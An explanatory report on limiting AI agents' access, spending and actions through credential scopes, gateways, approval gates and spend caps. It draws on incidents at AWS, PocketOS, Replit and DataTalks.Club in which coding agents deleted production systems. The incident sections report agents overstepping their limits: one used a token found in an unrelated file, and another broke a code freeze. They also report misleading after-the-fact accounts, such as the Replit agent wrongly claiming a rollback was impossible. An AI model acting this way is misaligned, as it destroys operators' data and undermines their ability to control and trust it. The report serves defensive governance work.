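# How organisations limit what AI agents spend, access and send

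## Agents that act for an organisation, and the ways to limit them

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own steps toward a goal and carries them out using tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent assigned to chase unpaid invoices can look up the accounts, write the reminders and send them without human input between steps. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers, buy supplies and search internal records. This work requires access to important resources, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a payment account, and an organisation that grants this access has to decide how to limit what the agent can do.

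Large firms have increased their use of agents fastest. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey between 4 May and 8 June 2026. At organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. Respondents were describing their own employers, and "scaling" can mean different things. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports on a survey of 500 enterprises by the IT company Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research, which used a stricter measure. Only 16% reported enterprise-wide deployment, almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and 12% were comfortable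 giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model cannot open a file or send a message. The organisation gives it instructions, which tell it how to do its work; tools, which are programs it can call, for example to search a mailbox; often a memory, which stores notes from earlier work; and credentials. A credential is a key, password or access token (a string of characters) that a system accepts as proof that a request may proceed.

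The software that connects these parts is called the harness. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its coding product Claude Code as a harness with Claude as the model inside it. The harness gives the model access to files, checks permissions and runs a loop of gathering context, taking an action and verifying the result until the task is done.

Suppose an accounts manager types a request to remind every customer whose invoice is more than thirty days overdue. The harness combines the request with the agent's standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and passes the text to the model. The model produces a short piece of structured text requesting an invoice search with a thirty-day filter. The harness attaches the credential for the accounting system and sends the query. The search returns eleven invoices. The harness adds them to the text and runs the model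 again, and this time the model produces a request for the customers' addresses. A few rounds later, the model produces a call to the email tool with a recipient, subject and body. The harness forwards the call with an access token to the mail service, which checks the token and sends the message.

Nothing had left the company until that last step. The model proposed the email in text, and other software used the mail service to send it. Software could have refused at several points between the proposal and the delivery. It also matters that nobody had written down the sequence of steps beforehand. If one customer's address had been missing, the model might have searched the web for it or guessed.

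An employee doing the same job might notice that one of the late payers is in a legal dispute with the firm, and would ask someone before writing. A conventional program would match the invoice, fill in the template and send the message, as its developers had specified, and would halt with an error if it could not match something. An agent works as fast as the program but has roughly as much freedom as the employee to decide what to do, and it may or may not ask before acting.

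OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody had asked the agent to do. An employee would recognise a new commitment and refer it to a manager. Conventional payment software would stop, because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal is part of its job. An organisation can tell its agents to ask in such cases, and they often will, but the model's output varies, so an agent may sometimes go ahead without asking.

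### One rule in three forms

Many companies would want a rule against emailing customers without approval. It can exist as a written policy, an instruction or an enforced control.

A written policy states what people or agents may do, but it has no technical effect of its own. If a staff handbook requires approval for messages to customers, that rule does not affect the model's output unless someone puts it into the agent's input, and the mail service will still deliver any message that arrives with a valid token. A policy takes effect only when people act on it. A manager who has read it may decline to connect the agent to the mailbox. An engineer building a check needs it to settle what counts as a customer, who may approve a message, and whether an automatic receipt needs approval.

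An instruction is text given to the model, such as a rules file or a system prompt (standing text that the operator places ahead of each task). It influences the model's behaviour but cannot block an action. An instruction never to send emails usually helps, because it makes the model more likely to write a draft for the manager and less likely to call the email tool. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes such an instruction as shifting the probabilities of the agent's possible courses of action, without stopping a forbidden one if the agent proposes it.

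*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for relying on instructions to limit an agent. Baracaldo, who works at IBM Research, describes a coding agent that deleted a production database after it was clearly told to change nothing. Such failures can happen without an attacker, because an ordinary error, such as a missing file, can lead an agent to take steps that its operators never wanted. An attacker can make matters worse by putting instructions in an email or web page, a technique known as prompt injection, and the model may follow those instead of its operators' instructions.

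In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". It advises keeping each file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence, and warns that the model may follow either of two conflicting instructions arbitrarily. For an action that must not happen, Anthropic points users to a hook, a small program that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block the call regardless of the model's output.

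In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) measured how well instructions prevent one kind of failure, in which a user without any malicious intent asks for something that would break company policy and the agent does it. Wu and Gong, who work at the software company Atlassian, wrote 60 office tasks of this kind and 60 harmless ones, and ran five models from early 2026 through them. In one task, the user asks the agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer, but one of the folder's three innocent-looking files is a planning document that only HR and management may see. With a prompt geared to getting tasks done, 286 of the 300 risky runs ended in a violation. When Wu and Gong added the company's general rules to the system prompt, the number fell to 122, ranging from 15 in 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 51 in 60 for GPT-5.4 nano.

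The instruction more than halved the violations with almost no downside, but agents still broke the rules in 41% of runs. Wu and Gong deliberately made the test hard by giving the agents rules without the facts needed to apply them, such as which file was for HR only. The 41% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents ignore rules in general. But missing facts are a problem for the email rule. To follow a rule against writing to customers without approval, an agent has to identify the person at a Gmail address as a customer. Even a more capable model can't do this without looking the address up or checking with someone.

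An enforced control is a mechanism outside the model that blocks, limits or delays an action regardless of the model's output. The simplest one for email is to limit a credential's scope, the set of actions and resources it permits. If the agent's access token only permits reading mail, the mail service will reject any attempt to send it, regardless of why the model proposed sending.

The service's owner decides what each scope permits, though, and the available scopes may not match the rule an organisation wants to enforce. Google offers separate scopes for reading Gmail and for sending, but its scope for managing drafts also permits sending, and none allows drafts alone. A company that wants its agent to prepare messages for a person to send therefore cannot enforce this with a Gmail scope. Microsoft's *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* permission does let an application create and edit mail without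 being able to send it. Neither company's scopes distinguish customers from other recipients, so withholding permission to send also stops the agent from writing to colleagues.

To enforce the rule as written, the company needs a gateway, which is software that an agent's requests must pass through and that can check, meter, log or refuse them. The gateway holds the mail credential instead of the agent. When the agent writes to an address in the customer database, the gateway stops the message at an approval gate, a point where an action waits until a person or an independent system permits it. The accounts manager reads the reminder and decides whether to release it. Messages to colleagues are sent without approval.

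This is much stronger than a sentence in a prompt, but it can still fail. If the customer database is out of date, the gateway will treat a new customer as a stranger. Wu and Gong saw this effect in their own enforcement software, which checks each proposed action against a record of the company's people and documents. With a complete record, it caught every violation in that test, but when they deleted 40% of the entries at random, it caught 62% on average. The agent may also be able to bypass the gateway, for example by updating a ticket in a support system that emails the customer whenever a ticket changes. And a manager who has to approve forty reminders in one morning may not read them all.

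Some rules, such as "Write politely to customers", are too vague for software to check with certainty. For these, Baracaldo accepts softer methods, which rely on a model's judgement, as the best available. She objects when a concrete rule could be enforced with a hard control but somebody has put a request in a prompt instead.

### Access, money and what remains

Most decisions about scope follow the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the access that the current task needs. The invoice agent should be able to read the list of unpaid invoices but have no access to payroll. Google similarly advises developers to choose the most narrowly focused scope possible. The principle is harder to follow with an agent than with a conventional program, because nobody knows in advance exactly which steps the agent will take, and people are tempted to grant a little extra access so that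 it does not get stuck.

Spending needs its own limits. An agent can spend money by buying things, and it also costs money to run, because providers charge for language model use by the model token, a unit of text unrelated to access tokens. An agent that retries a failed step all night can run up a large bill without buying anything. A hard cap is a spending limit that stops further spending once it is reached, whereas an alert only reports that the limit has been reached. If the invoice agent has a hard cap of $500 a month, its model stops answering once the agent has spent that amount, even if it is halfway through the reminders.

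In practice, spending can exceed even a "hard" limit. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes both kinds of limit. An alerts-only budget leaves the service running. A spend cap sends warnings at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, then pauses new use of the chosen service until the next month or until somebody lifts the cap. Requests already under way still finish, cost figures lag behind actual use, and the customer pays for any overshoot, so Google recommends setting the cap slightly below the true limit. Each cap covers one service in one project. An administrator who lifts the cap to resume work has no cap for the rest of the month unless they also raise the budget.

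An agent's blast radius is the harm it could still do with all enforced controls in place. For example, an invoice agent that has read-only access to the ledger and needs approval to send email could still copy what every customer owes into a document that the whole company can open.

### Preventing an action and finding out about it

Scopes, approval gates and hard caps apply before an agent's action takes effect. Other controls, such as budget alerts, only report afterwards. The most important of these is the audit log, which records who authorised an agent, what it did, which checks ran and what changed. If a customer complains about a rude reminder, the log should show which manager set the task, what the agent proposed and who released the message.

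Detection is more useful when the damage can be undone. A company can correct a wrong ledger entry at Friday's review, but it cannot take back an email containing another customer's debts, and an agent can send several hundred emails before anybody opens the log. Unlike prevention, detection can also show whether the preventive controls work. A run of refused requests in the log means that the agent keeps trying something it should not and that the controls are blocking it, while a delivered message with no recorded approval means that the approval step can be bypassed.

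Most organisations that deploy agents have rules for them, and the incidents, experiments and products of 2025 and 2026 let us examine when a written rule changes what a running agent does. In each case, it helps to trace the steps from the model's proposal to the completed action and look for a step where someone had arranged to enforce the rule.

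## Amazon's Kiro incident and the review rule for production changes

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AI agent had interrupted a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. They said that in mid-December 2025 AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays the report. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but the engineers did not have to get it.

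An environment is the set of servers, settings and connected services that an application runs on. Engineers often delete and rebuild test environments because that can be quicker than finding a fault. Doing the same in production, the live systems that customers depend on, makes the service unavailable until the rebuild finishes. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes Kiro's action as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds environments from a template.

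The damage was modest. Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China, but computing, storage and databases kept running. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that this outage and a second one were "small but entirely foreseeable".

### Amazon's reply

Amazon responded publicly on 20 February, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the interruption brief without giving a duration, and said no customer had contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected". In AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless its users configure it otherwise.

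The two accounts agree on more than the tone of Amazon's reply suggests. Amazon told the Financial Times that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, which concedes that they were. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon also announced "mandatory peer review for production access" as a new safeguard, which fits the report that nobody had needed a second approval in December.

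The clearest factual dispute is over the second outage, which the newspaper's sources linked to Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon, so the denial is about which part of the company had the outage.

Amazon's main argument is that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. As far as access controls go, this is right. If the engineer had typed the deletion command, AWS would have found the same permission in the same role and deleted the environment, and Cost Explorer would still have gone down. A narrower role or a compulsory second approval would have stopped both the engineer and the agent.

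An engineer with the same permissions might not have deleted the system. Someone who knows that customers are using it has good reason to try a smaller repair first, or at least to ask a colleague. People do make such mistakes, but agents seem prone to drastic repairs, and they also deleted production data in the Replit and PocketOS incidents. In an April 2026 post for customers, AWS security specialists explained that developers' credentials often carry broad permissions because human judgement serves as the safeguard. They added that an agent that inherits those permissions works without that judgement and at machine speed. An overly broad role can go unnoticed for years if the people who hold it are careful. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, but the agent chose to carry it out, if the newspaper's sources are right.

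If Kiro asks before every action by default, either somebody had turned that setting off or the engineer approved the deletion. Amazon's statements do not make clear which happened. Turning the setting back on would help only in the first case.

### How an agent inherits a person's permissions

An engineer signs in to AWS and takes on a role. AWS issues a temporary credential, which the engineer's laptop stores where other programs can use it. The engineer starts a coding agent on the same laptop and asks it to fix a fault. When the model proposes an AWS command, the harness runs it, and the AWS command-line software signs the request with the stored credential. The AWS access system then checks whether the role permits this action on this resource. If it does, the service carries out the request.

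AWS says its access rules cannot distinguish a command chosen by a person from one chosen by a model unless something adds a marker to the request. The Financial Times reported that AWS itself treated AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions as that engineer.

A review rule written for people can fail when an agent makes the change, even if everyone involved means to follow it. A rule that engineers must get a colleague's approval before changing production can work tolerably well without software to enforce it, because the engineer knows the rule and knows when a change is about to happen. But an engineer who asks an agent to fix a fault may never decide to delete anything, and so never reaches the point of asking a colleague. The agent may never have been given the rule, and the access system checks only the role.

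The engineer might also mistake accepting the agent's change for the required review, because two parties seem to have agreed to it. Only one person has considered the change, and that person may have read no more than a line of it.

Amazon's new safeguard could close this gap or leave most of it open, depending on what the company meant. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. It is also unclear whether "production access" means access for a period of time or permission for each change. If a colleague approves an hour of access, an agent using that role can do anything the role permits during that hour. If the colleague has to approve each change, they see the deletion before it happens.

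A company enforces the stricter version by removing the permission to change production from its engineers' everyday roles and giving it to a deployment system. That system applies the changes engineers submit only after a second person approves them. An agent running on an engineer's credential would then be unable to delete the environment directly. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally should not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

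AWS also lets customers treat agents differently from the people whose roles they use. When an agent's request goes through a server that AWS operates for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools and data, the server adds a marker to the request. AWS explained in March 2026 that a company can then write an access rule that refuses any deletion carrying the marker, while the engineer can still delete things by hand. The agent cannot remove the marker from a request that takes this route, because AWS adds it on its own side.

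However, coding agents can usually also run ordinary commands on the engineer's machine, and a deletion sent that way carries no marker, so the rule does not apply. For those requests, AWS tells customers to rely on narrow roles and on permission boundaries, which are limits a security team sets on what a role can ever do. In AWS's guidance on managing agents, the lowest maturity level is where agents and people share roles and the logs do not clearly separate the two. The arrangement that the Financial Times described inside AWS would fall at that level. At the next level, AWS expects each agent to have its own role.

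### The retail outages of March 2026

Within weeks Amazon was discussing review rules again, this time for its shopping site. The site had four high-severity incidents in one week. In the worst, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, made the outages a subject of the weekly technology meeting on 10 March.

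*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) combines Financial Times and CNBC reporting based on internal documents. A briefing for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Treadwell also acknowledged that best practices and safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

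*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the Financial Times's account of an email in which Treadwell said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement exists, and said again in a public statement on 11 March that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved code written by AI. According to Amazon, the engineer in that one incident had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

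According to NDTV, internal documents that Business Insider obtained describe a 90-day "code safety reset" covering roughly 335 systems whose failure directly affects customers. Engineers changing those systems must have two people review their work and must use an internal tool for documentation and approval. If these requirements apply to every engineer, whether or not they used AI, then Amazon did tighten its approvals but could still truthfully deny having a special rule for AI users.

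The same documents partly support Amazon. They link the AI assistant Q to an outage on 2 March, when shoppers saw wrong delivery times and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. They trace the much larger outage of 5 March, when Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, to a production change that somebody deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. NDTV's summary doesn't connect AI to that change. Amazon already had a review process, but someone was able to deploy without it. The December incident involved the same weakness, but the 5 March outage did far more damage, apparently without an agent.

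The wiki incident suggests that a human in the loop is not sufficient protection. The AI tool's advice could affect the shopping site only through a person, who read it and acted on it. Amazon maintains that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. The second point is useful because limiting how far a mistake can spread helps whatever the source of the mistake. The first is hard to reconcile with Amazon's own description of the advice. Amazon also said that it had updated its internal guidance, which adds more written policy even though the bad advice came from an outdated page of internal guidance.

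A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes would have been difficult to apply to this case, because the engineer had taken advice from a tool but the resulting change contained no AI-written code. Software cannot reliably detect AI assistance by inspecting a change, so the rule would depend on engineers declaring how they had worked. A rule that covers every change to a listed system avoids this problem, because the deployment system only has to identify which system the change affects.

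### What reviewers cost and what they catch

The broader rule takes up engineers' time, mostly that of experienced engineers. If agents raise a team's output from 40 changes a week to 80, and each review takes half an hour, having two people review every change would take 80 hours a week. That is the full working time of two engineers and twice what the same rule required before. If reviewers hurry to keep up, the company still pays for much of that time, but the changes get less scrutiny.

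Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, argues that Amazon has been laying off the people its remedy needs. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Roytburg says the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, so the totals do not show how many potential reviewers left. Still, Amazon was asking for more review while employing fewer people and encouraging those who remained to produce more code with AI.

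People who distrust AI may still not check its work. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, about 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's shared history). SonarSource sells code-scanning software, so it has an interest in the result.

The best figures on habitual approval come from Anthropic, whose Claude Code asks users for permission before it runs commands, much as Kiro does. In March 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate does not by itself show inattention, since most commands are harmless and should be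 approved. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval, so they were evidently willing to object when they had a whole course of action to consider.

Anthropic also commissioned a direct test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live service. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces these prompts. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes stayed the same throughout each session.

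The study tested people approving their own agent's commands, and a colleague reading a proposed change may well do better. If a second reviewer were no more attentive than the study's participants and judged independently, the two together would catch about 25% of dangerous commands. They could catch fewer if each relied on the other to check carefully.

Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Kiro's users may behave differently, but the figure suggests that a vendor can infer little from a safe default about the settings on a particular engineer's laptop.

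Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, has a separate model approve or block each risky action before it runs. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers. In the March evaluation, it did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The December incident may have involved the same confusion, if the agent treated an engineer's request to fix a fault as permission to delete the environment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

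People can only do that well if few decisions reach them. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes such an arrangement on Amazon's Kiro team. After an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an agent investigated for under 14 minutes, then posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step. The on-call engineer read the brief and decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. The team can put the rest behind an approval gate, which would leave a person about 31 of every thousand calls to consider.

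## The PocketOS deletion and the scope of an agent's credentials

At Amazon, Kiro worked with the permissions of the engineer running it. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms, deleted the production database using an access token that nobody had given it. The agent had found the token in a file on a company computer.

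PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X on 25 April in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The previous afternoon, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the software where developers test changes before release. The agent was built into Cursor, a code editor, and was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

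The agent needed a Railway token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single deletion request, which erased the production database on the volume along with the volume's backups. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. The newest backup he could still restore was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

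### What Railway recovered and changed

Crane got his customers working again on the three-month-old backup, with large gaps in their data. Railway recovered the rest on Sunday. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also described the recovery as apparently complete. PocketOS was therefore without its current data for about two days. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's reply gives the length of the full outage.

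Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, and that more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Cooper said the recovery took 30 minutes, and that Crane gave the same figure once he had his data. Both accounts can be true, because Cooper was counting from when he and Crane got in touch directly.

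Crane and Abdelwahab also disagreed about the backups. Crane concluded that Railway kept them inside the volume they were meant to protect, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. On Saturday, though, Crane could not see or restore a recent backup. A copy that only the provider can reach is protected from the customer's agent, but the customer has to wait for the provider's staff to restore it.

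Cooper told ABC News that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint", an old route into Railway's systems that lacked the usual delay. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours, but a request through its API, the interface that programs use, deleted the volume immediately. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the request was permanent. A forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), shows an employee explaining the same thing to a customer who had deleted the wrong volume on 13 April. The thread does not mention an agent. The warning was accurate, but as a written policy it did nothing to slow a request from someone who had not read it.

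Within a week, Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). It also began delaying backup deletions, and Abdelwahab promised to make it clearer how much access each kind of token gives.

### What the token permitted

Crane's team had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. Nothing in the token recorded that purpose. A program makes a request to Railway by sending the token, the name of an operation (in this case *volumeDelete*) and the ID of the volume. If the token is valid and covers that volume, Railway's server carries out the operation.

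Ideally, a token for domain work would permit only changes to domains in one project. Railway's *Public API* describes three kinds of token that customers can create in its dashboard, which differ only in the resources they cover. An account token covers everything its owner can reach, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment within one project. PocketOS's token was an account token. Railway now advises customers to treat even a workspace token as equivalent to admin access.

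Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it permitted everything. Abdelwahab answered that the right scope existed but that the process of creating a token had not made the choice obvious. Railway is right that PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. If the token had covered only staging, Railway would have refused to delete a production volume.

But the token was for managing domains, and the domains that customers use presumably belonged to production. The narrowest token for that purpose would have been a project token for the production environment. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, points out that such a token can also delete production volumes. In *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, the Railway customer 0xsikipon found that project tokens could create and delete volumes but not rename them. So PocketOS could have followed the principle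 of least privilege as far as Railway's tokens allowed and still lost the database.

Staging and production were separate environments at Railway, but the agent was working on a computer that held an account token, which is valid in both. The separation therefore did not protect production from requests made with that token. The agent's request also specified a volume but not an environment. Railway's documentation distinguishes a volume from its "instance" in a particular environment, so the agent may have picked an ID that staging and production shared, though neither Crane nor Abdelwahab confirms this.

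PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes Crane accepting part of the blame: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." He also held Cursor responsible, because it advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands. The Daily WTF replied that users can switch off command approvals, and Crane did not say in his post whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands. Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway recovered the data.

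### Replit and DataTalks.Club

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes the code and Replit hosts the result. In July 2025 he reported that the agent had deleted the entire production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent had also broken a rule to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to Analytics India Magazine.

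The freeze and the rule were instructions that left the agent's access to the database unchanged. An enforced freeze would have removed its permission to change anything until Lemkin restored it. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit was then using a single database for preview, testing and production, so even an agent that kept to testing would have been working on live data. Lemkin said the app was only a demonstration, although the data was real, and estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

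Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said Replit had started to separate development databases from production ones automatically. Fortune (2025) adds that Replit improved its rollback systems and was introducing a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes without putting live code at risk. Such a mode enforces a limit only if the software withholds the tools for making changes. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which an agent acknowledged an order to run nothing and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in the enforcement of Cursor's Plan Mode.

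At DataTalks.Club, which offers online data courses, the owner, Grigorev, was watching the agent and let it go ahead with the deletion. This happened late on 26 February 2026, and the press reported it in March. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* explains that he was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. He managed both sites with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written configuration. Terraform uses a state file to list the resources it manages, and the command *terraform destroy* deletes everything on that list.

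Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without that record of what already existed, Terraform began to build a second copy of the infrastructure. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. While the agent worked, he copied over the Terraform folder from the old computer so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then proposed *terraform destroy* as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates.

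That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he did not stop it. The command deleted the course platform, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects, and all the automatic database snapshots. AWS support found a snapshot that he could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get a quick answer, he had upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill.

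The agent had not broken a rule or gone looking for credentials. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that Grigorev teaches Terraform. He had missed the change of state file, and the agent's description of the command gave him no reason to suspect that the list now included the course platform. His approval was a weak control because he accepted the reason for the deletion without checking what it would remove.

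### The agents' explanations

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied with a list of rules it had broken and the sentence "I violated every principle I was given". A model answers such a question by generating text that fits the conversation so far, which here probably included the rules, the deletion command and its result. An apology that cites the rules is a likely continuation whether or not it describes what led to the command. Crane called the reply a confession and presented it as the agent "on the record", but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and The Daily WTF both warn against reading it as an explanation.

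Part of it is inaccurate even as a list of broken rules. One rule it quoted forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks changes to code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule as written did not cover the deletion. A person would probably see that the same caution should apply.

The Replit agent's explanations were worse. According to Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had relied on the agent's account, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

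Logs can show which command an agent ran and which token it used, but they are less helpful for explaining why it ran the command. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which is plausible given its task. Text that the model produced before sending the request would be better evidence, but Crane's post quotes only what it wrote afterwards.

Crane stressed that PocketOS had been using the best model available. Later models have made similar mistakes. Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (July 2026) that Claude Opus 5 had confused a production environment with a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. The model, too, generated an admission of fault.

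### Controls and what they cost

Separate credentials for each environment would probably have prevented all three deletions, if the agents could not read the production credentials. PocketOS's agent would have found only a staging token. Replit's would have had access to a development database, and Grigorev's to an AWS account that contained only the new website. Credentials that expire after each task would have reduced the risk further, since PocketOS's token was left over from other work.

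Separation means more accounts and tokens to look after, and some delay whenever a developer needs to fix something in production. Teams also have to keep separate databases in sync, or a change that works in testing may fail when customers get it. They deal with the extra work and delays every week but see the benefit only when something goes wrong. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep his two sites separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

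Delayed deletion leaves time to reverse a mistaken request that gets through. If the 48-hour delay that Railway already had on its website had also covered the agent's request, Crane could have undone the deletion on Friday afternoon. If AWS had delayed deleting Grigorev's database and snapshots, he would have avoided most of his 24-hour wait. A delay on deleting whole volumes might not have been enough for Lemkin, because an agent can erase the records in a database without deleting the volume.

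The delay before deletion soon caused problems for Railway's customers. One could not reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit, and Railway replied in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* that customers could not force the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, mistook the delay for a fault and kept repeating the deletion request. Letting customers skip the wait would have helped both, but an agent with the same token might have been able to skip it too.

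After a customer replaced a production volume by mistake in May 2026, Railway told muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, that the 48-hour delay applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping it. Wiping still deletes all of the volume's backups, according to Railway's documentation from August.

Backups outside the agent's reach would have shortened the recovery, though they would not have prevented any of the deletions. The backups have to be stored under a credential that the agent cannot use, and somebody has to check that they work. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, an automated job also builds a new database from the latest backup, runs a simple query to check that it is usable, and then stops the database so he pays only for storage. Somebody has to set up and maintain this process, and each copy is another store of personal data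 to protect. A backup also lacks any data added after it was made, and one made at 2 a.m. would have been 21 hours old when Grigorev's agent deleted the database at about 11 p.m.

Relying on the provider's hidden copies is cheaper, and it worked for Crane and Grigorev, but neither knew in advance that it would. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which months of work were lost.

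Crane's main demand was that providers require confirmation before a destructive operation, for example by making the user type the volume's name. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, objected that an agent would type the name itself. They were right about any confirmation sent through the same API. A text message to the account's owner would be harder for the agent to answer, as long as the agent had no access to the owner's phone.

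The message must also identify what the provider is about to delete. Grigorev might well have approved a request to "remove duplicate resources", but a list that included the course database would have given him a reason to stop. One commenter had built an API that first returns a one-time code and a list of everything a request would change, then makes the change only when it receives the code. If the agent receives the code, it can complete the deletion alone, so the provider would have to send the code to a person.

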